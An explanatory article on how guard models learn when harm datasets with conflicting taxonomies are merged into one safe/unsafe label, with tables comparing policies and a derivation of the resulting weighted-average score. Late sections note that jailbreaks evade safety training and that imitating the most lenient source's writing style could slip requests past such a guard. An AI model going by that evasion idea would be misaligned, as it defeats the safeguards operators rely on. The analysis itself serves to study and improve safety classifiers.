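# What a guard model learns when incompatible harm taxonomies are merged into one label

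## What is a guard model, and how do several harm taxonomies become one label?

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt to an AI system, or the system's response, as harmful or not. It runs separately from the large language model that writes the response, and the application can use its label to block a request or withhold an answer. The language model's own safety training also helps prevent harmful responses, but users can often get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request.

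Developers can place a guard before the language model, where it reads only the user's prompt, or after it, where it reads both the prompt and the response. Many guards do both. When Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) put their guard between users and a language model in *WildGuard*, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%.

A guard's output is short. In a format that NVIDIA documents, the guard receives an instruction, a numbered list of unsafe content categories and the conversation. It returns one verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" for the user's message and another for the response, along with a list of any categories that the conversation violates. The guard in *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) returns three verdicts, which cover whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Refusal needs its own verdict because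 a harmless response can be either help or a refusal. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The model may explain how or decline to discuss violence, and neither answer is harmful.

A guard learns these verdicts from examples that people or other AI models have already labelled according to a rule. Part of that rule is a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) built one for NVIDIA with 13 main risk categories, such as violence, harassment and privacy, and nine rarer ones. They point out that annotators also need to know how to tell a violation in each category from harmless content that only resembles one. The full rule, called the labelling policy, consists of the taxonomy, the threshold of severity and the treatment of context. Two teams can share a taxonomy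 almost word for word and still have different labelling policies, for example if only one of them allows dark humour.

A source dataset is a collection of examples with its own labelling policy. When developers pool several source datasets to train one guard, they usually reduce each example's labels to a single safe/unsafe value, called the merged label.

### Why developers pool datasets

Human labels are expensive. For the first Aegis dataset, Ghosh and colleagues employed 12 annotators and collected at least three annotations per item, a total of 86,736 for about 26,500 conversations. Even so, threats received only 91 labels and sexual content involving minors 66, compared with 2,979 for criminal planning. The annotators agreed with each other roughly 74% of the time.

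The datasets also have different gaps in coverage. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) compared the topics in *AEGIS2.0*, a later release of Aegis, with those in WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard guard. They found that WildGuardMix had little on child sexual abuse and suicide, while Aegis had little on the financial and environmental topics that were common in WildGuardMix. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of guards that write out their reasoning, uses both datasets, partly because their taxonomies are complementary, and treats the combination as protection against the biases of any single dataset. That is a fair argument about coverage, but it leaves open what happens where the two labelling policies disagree.

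### The GuardReasoner training set

GuardReasoner is a useful pipeline to follow because Liu and colleagues published its data sources. They used four: WildGuardTrain, which is the training part of WildGuardMix; the first release of Aegis; *BeaverTails* (2023), which supplies question-and-answer pairs; and LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), which supplies real conversations between users and a chatbot.

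| Source dataset | Rows in the pool | Share | What the original label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTrain | 86,759 | 68.0% | Harmful or not, for the prompt and for any response; refusal or compliance |
| BeaverTails | 27,186 | 21.3% | Harmlessness of the question and answer as a whole, across 14 categories |
| Aegis 1.0 | 10,798 | 8.5% | Risk categories, "Safe" or "Needs Caution", for the whole dialogue |
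| ToxicChat | 2,801 | 2.2% | Toxic or not |

The total is 127,544 rows. All of them have to end up as "harmful" or "unharmful", and the route differs by source.

WildGuardTrain already has binary labels, so it needs no conversion, but it also combines data from several sources. About 87% of its rows are synthetic, and Han and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the labels of the synthetic prompts and responses. On a sample of 500, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of prompts but only 82% of responses. Another 1,888 prompts come from real conversations, and their labels come from OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier with its own taxonomy. A further 9,491 come from older safety datasets, including the prompts that make up the Aegis training data. An Aegis prompt can therefore enter the GuardReasoner pool twice, once under each dataset's labelling policy.

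The difficulty with BeaverTails is that its annotators judged whether each question-answer pair as a whole was free of risk. A dangerous question with a defusing answer can therefore count as harmless, so the label can be used for the response but not for the prompt.

Aegis has the same difficulty in reverse, since its annotators also judged whole dialogues and an "unsafe" label may refer only to what the user wrote. For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues compared giving each response its conversation's label with giving it a separate label from a panel of three language models. The texts were the same, but the guard's F1 score on responses (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms) was above 0.75 on two benchmarks with the separate labels and just over 0.5 with the conversation labels.

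Aegis labels also become binary in two steps. The documented procedure for Aegis 2.0 starts from 24 possible labels, keeps "Safe" and "Needs Caution", and turns the other 22 into "Unsafe". Anyone who adds Aegis to a pool must then count "Needs Caution", which is for ambiguous text, as either safe or unsafe, and the merged label keeps no record of that choice. "Needs Caution" is the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 conversations that people annotated for Aegis 2.0, about 13%.

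ToxicChat's labels are binary from the start, but people did not assign all of the "non-toxic" ones. LMSYS first ran Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, over part of the data and left 4,668 low-scoring items without human annotation. Of the 10,166 items in the release, people annotated 5,634. The training split has 5,082 rows, about half the release, and Liu and colleagues kept 2,801 of them in the final pool. That is also about half of the human-annotated total, which suggests that they dropped the rows no person had annotated.

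Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, each prompt, its response and the existing labels from the sources, and asked for step-by-step reasoning that agreed with those labels. This produced 460,659 reasoning steps, between three and four per row. If two sources label similar texts in opposite ways, the procedure produces a fluent justification for each label. *Safety Through Reasoning* instead showed its teacher model the taxonomy of the dataset that each example came from.

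Training then fits the guard to maximise

P(R, Y | I, X, S),

the probability of the reasoning R and the labels Y, given an instruction I, the user's prompt X and the response S. No term to the right of the bar identifies the source dataset. Unless the text itself gives its origin away, the guard has no means of telling whether it should judge by the Aegis policy or by the WildGuard one.

A second training stage concentrates on hard examples. Liu and colleagues had the guard answer each training example several times and collected the examples where only some of its answers matched the source's label. They then trained it to prefer the matching answers, giving up to 20% more weight to examples where most of its answers had not matched. Texts on which the source policies disagree could easily end up in this set, so the stage may train the guard most heavily where the labels are least consistent.

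### How categories in two taxonomies relate

A developer who wanted to keep the categories would need a crosswalk, a table that maps one classification's categories to another's. Ghosh and colleagues made a small one from OpenAI's moderation categories to those of Aegis 2.0 to score how well their guard predicted categories. This crosswalk and their earlier comparison of Aegis with Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, together include an example of each way a source category can relate to a target category.

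| Relation of source to target | Source category | Target category |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Self-harm (OpenAI) | Suicide and Self Harm (Aegis) |
| Narrower | Sexual Minor (Aegis) | Sexual content, with no separate category for minors (Llama Guard) |
| Broader | Violence and Hate (Llama Guard) | Violence (Aegis) |
| Partly overlapping | Harassment (OpenAI) | Profanity (Aegis) |
| No counterpart | Controlled/Regulated Substances (Aegis) | None (OpenAI) |

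Examples from a narrower category can safely move into a broader one. Every Aegis example of sexual content involving minors, for instance, belongs in Llama Guard's sexual category. This is a many-to-one mapping, in which several source categories go to one target and the original category is lost. Moving examples from a broader category to a narrower one is harder, because someone has to reread each "Violence and Hate" example to see whether it contains any violence. When categories only partly overlap, as harassment and profanity do, rereading is necessary in both directions, because each category includes examples that don't belong in the other.

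The merged label is the most extreme many-to-one mapping available, and it makes much of this trouble disappear. If both taxonomies treat violence and hate as unsafe, it makes no difference to a binary label whether they file them together or apart. The trouble that remains concerns texts that one source calls unsafe and another calls safe, which can happen even between categories with the same name. (The published taxonomies differ in many more places than these five.)

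### Boundary conflicts and scope gaps

A boundary conflict occurs when two labelling policies give the same text opposite labels. For example, the Aegis 2.0 instructions to annotators list the sentence "Off-course you want to hurt me!" under "Needs Caution". Whether the sentence is labelled harmful depends on whether a policy maps that category to unsafe or safe. NVIDIA's own materials are inconsistent on this. The models in the Aegis 2.0 paper treat the category as safe, while the guard format that NVIDIA documents lists it among the unsafe categories.

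In the first Aegis paper, Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard on the same data, a "defensive" one that treated "Needs Caution" as unsafe and a "permissive" one that treated it as safe. The permissive guard had the higher F1 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (0.77 against 0.68), and the defensive guard had the higher F1 on Aegis's own test set (0.85 against 0.76). *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) reports that the ambiguous items in the Aegis test set count as unsafe, which partly explains the defensive guard's higher score there. Ghosh and colleagues also measured how well each guard's scores separated unsafe from safe text regardless of the cut-off. By that measure, the two guards were within 0.004 of each other on all three benchmarks. This suggests that the mapping mostly moved the cut-off and did little to change which texts the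 guards scored as more unsafe.

A scope gap is a harm that one dataset never labels, so examples of it there count as safe by default. For instance, Aegis has a category that covers asking where to buy illegal drugs, but OpenAI's categories, as the crosswalk lists them, do not cover it. The labels on WildGuardTrain's real-world prompts are based on OpenAI's classifier, so such a request could be labeled benign in WildGuardTrain and harmful in Aegis. GuardReasoner's pool contains both datasets.

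Boundary conflicts and scope gaps look identical in a column of merged labels, since both appear as similar texts with opposite values, but they need different repairs. In a boundary conflict, both policies cover the text but classify it differently. More annotation under the same policies will only reproduce the disagreement, so somebody has to choose between them. In a scope gap, one policy doesn't cover the harm, so its "safe" label means that nobody looked for it. Relabeling those rows under the wider taxonomy could correct them.

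A guard trained on such a pool still has to return one verdict for every text. Its learned harm concept is the set of texts it flags, and this set may not match any definition its developers wrote down. WildGuardTrain supplies two thirds of GuardReasoner's rows, but the guard does not necessarily learn WildGuardTrain's definition of harm, because the other sources may supply most of the examples on topics where WildGuardTrain has few.

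## Where do published harm taxonomies disagree?

Published harm taxonomies differ much more in their definitions than in their category names. Most have some version of violence, hate, self-harm and sexual content. The table below compares six labelling policies that developers often train or test guards on. Four are from the datasets in GuardReasoner's pool, using the later release of Aegis. The other two are OpenAI's moderation taxonomy and the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.

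Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published OpenAI's definitions in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) defines 13 hazard categories and includes tests for seven of them. The MLCommons row uses the 12 categories that Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) adopted for *SalamahBench*, a safety benchmark for Arabic language models.

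| Policy | Categories | Unit labelled | Where harm begins | Notable exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 13, in four groups | Prompt and response separately, plus refusal | A request that a language model should refuse | Harmless requests that only sound dangerous |
| BeaverTails | 14 | Question and answer as a pair | The pair as a whole carries a risk | Dangerous questions with defusing answers |
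| Aegis 2.0 | 12 core, 9 finer | Whole conversation, with separate response labels from language models | One swear word can be enough; doubtful text gets "Needs Caution" | General information, education, history |
| ToxicChat | None | The user's first prompt | Offensive content, under a definition borrowed from a 2019 paper | The chatbot's responses and all later turns |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5, with 8 labels | A single text | Written severity grades for sexual content, hate and violence | Crime, drugs, weapons, privacy; sex education; hate speech quoted for comment |
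| MLCommons | 12 | Response | For most crimes, a response that enables, encourages or instructs | Profanity and general harassment |

The labeling policies of WildGuardMix and BeaverTails are less clear than the table suggests. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that both datasets come without detailed annotation guidelines, so readers have to infer much of each policy from the category names and from how the data was made.

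### What each policy covers

Aegis 2.0 has the widest reach of the six. Its controlled substances category covers helping people to use "illegal drugs, tobacco, alcohol, and cannabis", so read literally, it includes a request for a whisky recommendation. BeaverTails' category for drug abuse, weapons and banned substances would not normally include whisky.

Aegis also treats a confession to a crime as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues added confessions because a user might confess to a chatbot, and spotting this could help prevent something worse. That is a good reason to flag a message for a person to review but a weak one for refusing to answer it, and the merged label uses the same value for both.

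Taxonomies also disagree about privacy. The written Aegis policy covers requests for personal information and any mention of details such as a name, address or phone number. But Han and colleagues' harmless prompts include requests for the address of the World Health Organization's main office and for Captain Ahab's social security number. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *POLY-GUARD* that a privacy violation can mean very different things on social media and in a human resources department. They extracted over 400 risk categories from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and education. They call the taxonomies behind earlier guard benchmarks ad hoc, because each organisation devised its own.

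Some harms have their own category in only some of these taxonomies. Only BeaverTails has one for animal abuse, and only the MLCommons list has one for defamation. WildGuardMix, Aegis and the MLCommons list have a category for copyright, but BeaverTails and OpenAI's taxonomy do not.

Published comparisons of taxonomies are sometimes wrong about these gaps. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* includes a table that matches other taxonomies to the seven tested hazards. It enters "None" for child sexual exploitation under OpenAI, but this gap does not exist, because OpenAI's taxonomy has a separate label for sexual content involving minors. Ghosh and colleagues also describe their separate category for minors as a departure from OpenAI's taxonomy, although their own crosswalk pairs it with that OpenAI label. The MLCommons table also counts OpenAI's "Violence" category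 as covering weapons of mass destruction, but does not count the "Violence" category in Microsoft's Azure filter as doing so.

### Where severity begins

OpenAI's policy is the most explicit about severity. It grades sexual content as non-erotic material such as sex education (S0), legal erotic content (S1), acts that might be illegal (S2), or content involving minors (S3). It grades violent content as neutral depictions in context (V0), threats or support for violence (V1), or extremely graphic violence (V2). Anything graded 1 or higher counts as undesired.

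The MLCommons definition of violent crimes covers responses that "enable, encourage, or provide instructions for violent crimes against people or animals". A gory description of a battle does none of these, so the definition excludes it. But the same text could be V2 under OpenAI's policy, and the Aegis policy also rules out "unpleasant vivid violent imagery".

Taxonomies differ similarly on sexual content. Aegis and the MLCommons list both cover only sexually explicit material. The policy in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guards from Alibaba, covers "any sexual imagery, references, or descriptions featuring individuals". That wording could include a passing mention of an affair in a plot summary.

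Aegis sets a lower threshold for swearing than OpenAI does. Its profanity category includes offensive words used with no target and no intention to act on them. OpenAI has no profanity category. Its nearest equivalent is harassment, which covers content that someone could use to torment or annoy a real person.

Taxonomies can use the same category name for different levels of severity. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual content moderator, maps several taxonomies to a scheme with two severity levels in some categories. It places OpenAI's self-harm category at level 1 and other taxonomies' self-harm categories at level 2, the more severe. It splits the self-harm category of SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of test prompts, placing requests for information about self-harm at level 1 and requests for instructions at level 2. The mapping also loses distinctions, because it puts OpenAI's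 general sexual category and OpenAI's category for sexual content involving minors at the same level.

### Topic or intent

A policy can label a text by its topic or by what its writer is trying to do. WildGuardMix mostly uses the writer's aim. Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as a question about how to "fire away with questions in a debate". They also included harmless prompts on grim subjects, such as one about the motives behind the attacks of September 11. A guard model can label these prompts correctly only if it learns that an alarming word or topic doesn't by itself make a prompt harmful.

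OpenAI's policy depends more on what the text contains. Markov and colleagues count "I will kill you" as violence, though they acknowledge that it might be acceptable in fiction. Focusing on content makes sense for their published dataset, whose texts come from a web crawl and from language models. Many of these texts are not requests, so annotators have no requester's intent to judge. Developers nonetheless use the dataset to test how well guards classify prompts.

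The Aegis annotator instructions combine the two approaches. They tell annotators to judge by context rather than individual words and to consider the speaker's intent, but also to notice whether the text makes them uncomfortable. The profanity rule applies regardless of intent. Two careful annotators could therefore both follow the guidelines and give opposite labels to a friendly message containing a swear word.

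ToxicChat began to account for intent partway through annotation. During the first round, Lin, Wang and colleagues, who built the dataset, noticed that some harmless-looking prompts were jailbreaks. They added a separate label for these prompts, which make up 1.75% of the dataset. Anyone who keeps only the toxicity label can no longer tell which prompts are jailbreaks, or why some harmless-looking text counts as toxic.

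### Judging a prompt by itself or by its answer

A chatbot asked "How do burglars choose which houses to rob?" could reply with general advice on locks and lighting, or with a plan for a break-in. Whether the question itself is unsafe depends on what the guard is for.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* distinguishes two approaches to borderline or risky prompts. A "trust-but-verify" policy lets a borderline prompt through on the assumption that the model will answer it safely. A "prevent-at-source" policy blocks a risky prompt before the model sees it, even if the answer would have been harmless.

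Both are reasonable in the right system. Strict prompt labels make sense for an application that never checks responses. If the application does check responses, blocking the burglary question adds less protection, and it denies an answer to every homeowner who asks. The correct prompt label therefore depends partly on the rest of the application, which is not described in the text the guard receives.

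The Qwen team proposed this distinction to explain why benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses. Its guard has a middle grade, "controversial", which the user can count as safe or unsafe. For the largest version, that choice changed F1 by 12 to 15 points on three of the seven English prompt benchmarks, but by no more than about 6 points on any English response benchmark. Counting "controversial" as unsafe fitted the Aegis labels better, while counting it as safe fitted the OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat labels better.

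This pattern fits the explanation but is not a test of it. OpenAI's taxonomy also has no category for most crimes, so it would label many risky prompts safe whatever its creators thought about blocking at the source. To separate the two causes, annotators would have to label the same prompts under both approaches, using the same list of harms.

Aegis 2.0 complicates the contrast, because some of its prompt labels depend on a response. For 12,168 of the human-annotated items, the conversation label covers both a prompt and a response. If that label was unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues also labelled the prompt unsafe. They reasoned that the prompt was either unsafe in itself or had led Mistral-7B, the model that wrote the responses, to produce an unsafe one. But Mistral-7B complied with many harmful requests, and some of the same conversations might have been safe with a more cautious model. The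 other 16,880 items are prompts without a response, which annotators had to judge on the prompt alone, so Aegis 2.0 already has two rules for labelling prompts before anyone pools it with another dataset.

### What happens to the middle grade

The "Needs Caution" counts in Aegis 2.0 show how much a binary label depends on how doubtful cases are treated. Of the 29,048 human-annotated examples, 10,196 have the majority label "safe", 15,012 "unsafe" and 3,840 "Needs Caution".

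| Treatment of "Needs Caution" | Unsafe examples | All examples | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe (permissive) | 15,012 | 29,048 | 51.7% |
| Count as unsafe (defensive) | 18,852 | 29,048 | 64.9% |
| Leave out | 15,012 | 25,208 | 59.6% |

The choice changes the share of examples labeled unsafe by 13 percentage points. The permissive version, which Ghosh and colleagues used for their models, has 14,036 examples in its "safe" class. In 27% of these, the majority of annotators had not called the text safe.

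Their justification is that products differ. Users of a gaming assistant may tolerate dark humour that would be out of place in a business product. This is a better argument for keeping the grade and letting each product decide than for fixing one answer in the training data, especially since the grade covers two different things. Under the annotator instructions, the grade is only for text that is unclear or lacks context. The policy given to one version of the guard also applies it to text that is toxic, unethical or contrary to social norms. Calling mildly toxic text safe changes the definition of harm, which is a different decision from guessing that text is safe when information is missing.

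Other datasets deal with doubtful examples before release. Han and colleagues gave the annotators of their test set an "unsure" option and then removed items on which no two annotators agreed. Lin and colleagues, who annotated ToxicChat themselves, discussed conflicting labels until they reached agreement. Both procedures produce cleaner labels, but anyone who later pools the datasets cannot find the doubtful examples and decide differently.

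*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* applies its "controversial" grade to texts for which models trained on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples gave conflicting predictions. These texts lie near the models' decision boundary and are not necessarily the ones people would argue about.

### Five borderline prompts

The author assigned the labels in this table by interpreting the written policies, without using annotators. An annotator might well apply the policies more leniently than they are written.

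| Prompt | WildGuardMix | Aegis 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | BeaverTails | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why won't this damn printer work?" | Safe | Unsafe (profanity) | Toxic if swearing alone counts | Safe | Safe with an ordinary answer | Safe with an ordinary answer |
| "Give me the full lyrics of a current hit song." | Unsafe (copyright) | Unsafe (copyright) | Safe | Safe | Probably safe (no copyright category) | Unsafe if the answer prints them |
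| "I shoplifted once at fifteen and still feel guilty." | Safe | Unsafe (confession) | Safe | Safe | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |
| "Lately I keep thinking about hurting myself." | Unclear | Unsafe (self-harm) | Safe | Safe | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |
| "How do burglars choose which houses to rob?" | Safe | Safe alone; with an answer, depends on its detail | Safe | Safe | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

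Aegis is the strictest, but the policies cannot all be ranked from lenient to strict. If swearing alone counts as toxic, ToxicChat flags the printer prompt and passes the lyrics prompt, while WildGuardMix does the reverse. Changing a guard's cut-off cannot switch it between these two policies, because they require the prompts to be ranked in opposite orders.

Two policies label the shoplifting prompt "safe" for different reasons. OpenAI's taxonomy has no category for theft, which is a scope gap. WildGuardMix covers assistance with illegal activities, but the user is not asking for help, so its disagreement with Aegis is a boundary conflict.

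The self-harm prompt probably matters most in practice. The Aegis policy lists "confessions or intent of self harm" as unsafe. OpenAI's 2022 definition requires a graphic description or support for self-harm, and this prompt has neither. WildGuardMix has a category for mental health crises, but it centers on whether a model should refuse, and refusal would be a poor response to someone in distress. An application could respond to an "unsafe" label by offering the user help or by ending the conversation, and you can't tell from the label alone which its annotators had in mind.

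### Disagreement under a single policy

People who work from the same instructions also disagree, so differences between policies don't explain every pair of opposite labels in a pool. For the WildGuardMix test set, Han and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.50 for harmful responses and 0.72 for refusals. Annotators therefore found refusals easier to recognise than harm.

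The raw agreement percentages for ToxicChat and Aegis are not comparable. Lin and colleagues report 96% agreement in a trial of 720 ToxicChat items, compared with 74% for Aegis, but only 7.2% of the trial items were toxic. Two annotators who each labeled that share of items toxic at random would agree about 87% of the time.

Oesterling and colleagues wanted to explain such disagreements without relying on annotators' own accounts of their decisions, which are often unreliable. They built an Annotator Policy Model for each annotator. They first marked which safety-related concepts appear in each text, such as ammunition or a model changing the subject, then fitted a simple model that predicts the annotator's labels from those concepts. One version is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts that leads the annotator to label a text "unsafe". Comparing two annotators' lists shows where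 their working definitions of harm differ.

To check the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to act as two annotators, one who considers weapons content safe and one who considers drug content safe. The fitted models recovered the difference from the labels alone. On real labels from five language models and from the original datasets, their predictions were right 71% to 91% of the time, which is enough to find patterns but leaves a fair amount of each annotator's behaviour unexplained.

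In the DICES dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. They were asked to judge the chatbot's responses, but some marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the response was fine. Others considered it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject without objecting, or to ask a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. In the reference labels, experts rated these responses safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either point.

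Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as an operational failure, which calls for better annotator training, and the other two as policy ambiguities, which call for clearer rules. They also describe value pluralism, in which people hold different views of harm. For example, annotators with a college education tended to mark a chatbot's suggestion of tea for a cough as unsafe, while those with less education tended to accept it. The researchers don't claim that education caused this difference, and clearer wording would not necessarily lead the two groups to agree.

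Annotators within a dataset disagree about the same questions that separate the published policies. WildGuardMix and BeaverTails differ on whether to judge the response or the whole exchange, and so do annotators within DICES. Majority voting hides these disagreements within each dataset, so the released labels look more uniform than the annotators' judgements.

The researchers also had five language models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons. Any two of the models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples. From this they estimate that relabelling BeaverTails with new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. The estimate is rough, because it extends results for language models on one category to people and the whole dataset. Still, it gives a sense of how much annotators might disagree under a single policy, which is the baseline needed to measure boundary conflicts.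 If annotators from two datasets disagree on 20% of a shared set of texts, differences between the policies may account for only a small part of that. Having several annotators label the same texts under each policy would show how much.

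## What does a classifier learn from labels that follow different rules?

Suppose that every annotator applies the policy of their own source dataset perfectly, so that the only disagreements in the pool are between policies. Each source s then labels a text x by a fixed rule f_s(x), which equals 1 if the policy makes x unsafe and 0 if it makes x safe. Let w_s(x) be the probability that a text like x, drawn from the pool, came from source s. A guard that fits the pool as well as possible learns

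g(x) = Σ_s w_s(x) f_s(x).

The guard's score is the share of similar texts in the pool that their sources label unsafe. This makes it a weighted average of the sources' labels, with weights that vary by kind of text, which is not how any of the policies defines harm.

The proof is short. Guards usually train on log loss. If the guard gives a text probability q of being unsafe, its loss is −log q when the label is "unsafe" and −log(1 − q) when the label is "safe". If a share p of the rows like this one have the label "unsafe", the average loss is

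−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The derivative with respect to q, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, which is the minimum because the curve is convex. The best score is therefore p, the share of unsafe labels. Each source contributes w_s(x) to that share if its rule labels x unsafe and 0 otherwise. *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) proves the same result for any number of classes and for squared error. If annotators within a source disagree, f_s(x) becomes a fraction between 0 and 1 and the formula still holds.

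The weights depend on the size of each source and on what it contains:

w_s(x) = n_s d_s(x) / Σ_t n_t d_t(x),

where n_s is the number of rows in source s and d_s(x) is how common texts like x are there. In GuardReasoner's pool, WildGuardTrain has 3.2 times as many rows as BeaverTails. If a topic is more than 3.2 times as common in BeaverTails, BeaverTails has the larger say on that topic.

Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2018), in *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation*, recommend almost the same formula for combining predictors from several sources into one that works on any mixture of them. They show that fixed weights can fail even on very simple problems, while weights that follow each source's local density succeed. They also remark that in many tasks the sources can reasonably share one labelling rule, since a picture of a dog shows a dog whichever collection it comes from.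 Harm labels from different taxonomies don't share one rule. The formula still predicts well which label the pool would give a text, but it doesn't give a developer one consistent definition of harm.

The closest published analogue concerns models that score chatbot responses during training. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a label but is missing from the model's input. One of their cases is HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters preferred the more helpful response and others preferred the response that avoided helping with harmful requests. They prove that a model trained on such comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. A guard judges one text at a time, so its training labels combine as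 a weighted average instead, but in both cases training combines the criteria without anyone choosing how.

### An example with three sources

Sources A, B and C supply 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 rows. All three contain the same proportion of a certain kind of prompt, such as questions about how burglars choose houses. A labels these prompts safe, while B and C label them unsafe. The guard gives them an unsafe score of 40,000/100,000 = 0.40, so with a threshold of 0.5 it lets them through.

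Suppose the developer thinks B has the best annotators and counts each of its rows twice. The score becomes 70,000/130,000 = 0.54, so the guard now flags these prompts, although no label has changed. The developer would get the same result without reweighting if this kind of prompt were twice as common in B as in the other two sources.

The table extends the example to every way in which the three sources can disagree.

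| Label in A | Label in B | Label in C | Score, original pool | Score, B counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.40 (pass) | 0.54 (flag) |
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | 0.60 (flag) | 0.46 (pass) |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | 0.30 (pass) | 0.46 (pass) |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | 0.70 (flag) | 0.54 (flag) |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | 0.10 (pass) | 0.08 (pass) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | 0.90 (flag) | 0.92 (flag) |

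In the original pool, the guard's verdict always matches A's label because A has more than half the weight. The 40,000 rows from B and C change the scores but none of the verdicts. Doubling B's weight leaves no source with a majority, so the guard flags whatever at least two sources flag, which is a definition of harm that no source's annotators used. C then has less than 8% of the weight, but its label decides the verdict whenever A and B disagree.

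In this example, a score of 0.40 reflects disagreement between three policies that each give a definite label, though it looks like moderate risk or an uncertain judgement. The threshold also works differently on disputed texts. Developers usually treat it as a setting for strictness, but here it determines which groups of sources can get a text flagged when the rest label it safe. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.35 in the original pool means that a text is flagged if B and C both label it harmful and A doesn't, but not if only B does.

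### When style reveals the source

The example assumed that the guard couldn't distinguish prompts from different sources. If it can, training favours using the source to predict the label, because this lowers the loss. On the disputed prompts, a guard that can't distinguish the sources has an average log loss of at least 0.67, while one that can distinguish them can predict every label and reduce the loss to zero.

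A prompt's style can change the guard's score even when it doesn't identify the source with certainty. Suppose one style is 20 times as common in A as in B or C. For a disputed prompt in that style, the weights are in the ratio 1,200 : 30 : 10, and the score drops from 0.40 to 0.03. If the style is instead 20 times as common in B, the ratio is 60 : 600 : 10 and the score rises to 0.91. As w_s(x) approaches 1 for one source, the guard applies that source's policy to anything written in its style. Two users could ask the same question and get opposite verdicts because one wrote a hasty line and the other a neat paragraph. Someone trying to get past the guard could find and imitate the style of the most lenient source.

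Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured a similar incentive with individual annotators instead of datasets. They added the annotator's identity to the input of a language model on three reading and reasoning tasks. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on one, from 82.9% to 84.5% on another, and from 53.6% to 55.3% on the third, though the last gain was not statistically significant. The models could also recognise many of the most productive annotators from the text alone. These results show that information about who produced a row can make a model more accurate, but the annotators wrote the examples as well as labelling them, so the gain may come from their writing habits and not from different standards.

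Classifiers are good at identifying the source dataset too. The evidence closest to guard models comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which pooled 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, benign prompts and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). A simple classifier using a language model's internal activations identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign texts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label.

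That figure is probably near the top of the range, because the pool included company emails and computer code, which look nothing alike. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, ran a harder test on seven datasets of ordinary chatbot conversations. They removed telltale markers, such as privacy placeholders, and hid the chatbot's responses. Their classifier still identified the source 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. On three of the datasets it reached 72.5%, and it reached 65% with 400 training examples from each, a small fraction of what a guard trains on.

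Their other results suggest the shortcut is hard to avoid. Leaving the chatbot's responses visible raised accuracy on the three datasets from 72.5% to 94.2%. A guard that judges responses has to read them, and all the responses in Aegis 2.0 came from one model, Mistral-7B. Matching pairs of datasets on topic, task, follow-up behaviour and length lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. Balancing the topics in a pool would therefore leave most of the signal.

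Cleaning up text doesn't remove every sign of which dataset it came from. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a classifier to distinguish two collections of web pages with similar filtering. It was right 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. When a language model rewrote every text with as little formatting as possible, a classifier trained on the rewrites was still right 66% of the time.

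A classifier that can identify a text's source may not use it to judge harm, and Fomin's evidence on whether classifiers do this is mixed. Classifiers trained on part of a dataset did much better on the rest of it than classifiers that had never seen the dataset. On one dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign texts, accuracy was 94.5% with training on part of the dataset and 69.1% without it. Unfamiliar kinds of attack could explain some of that drop. Fomin also identified 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them hardly changed the results, and he does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

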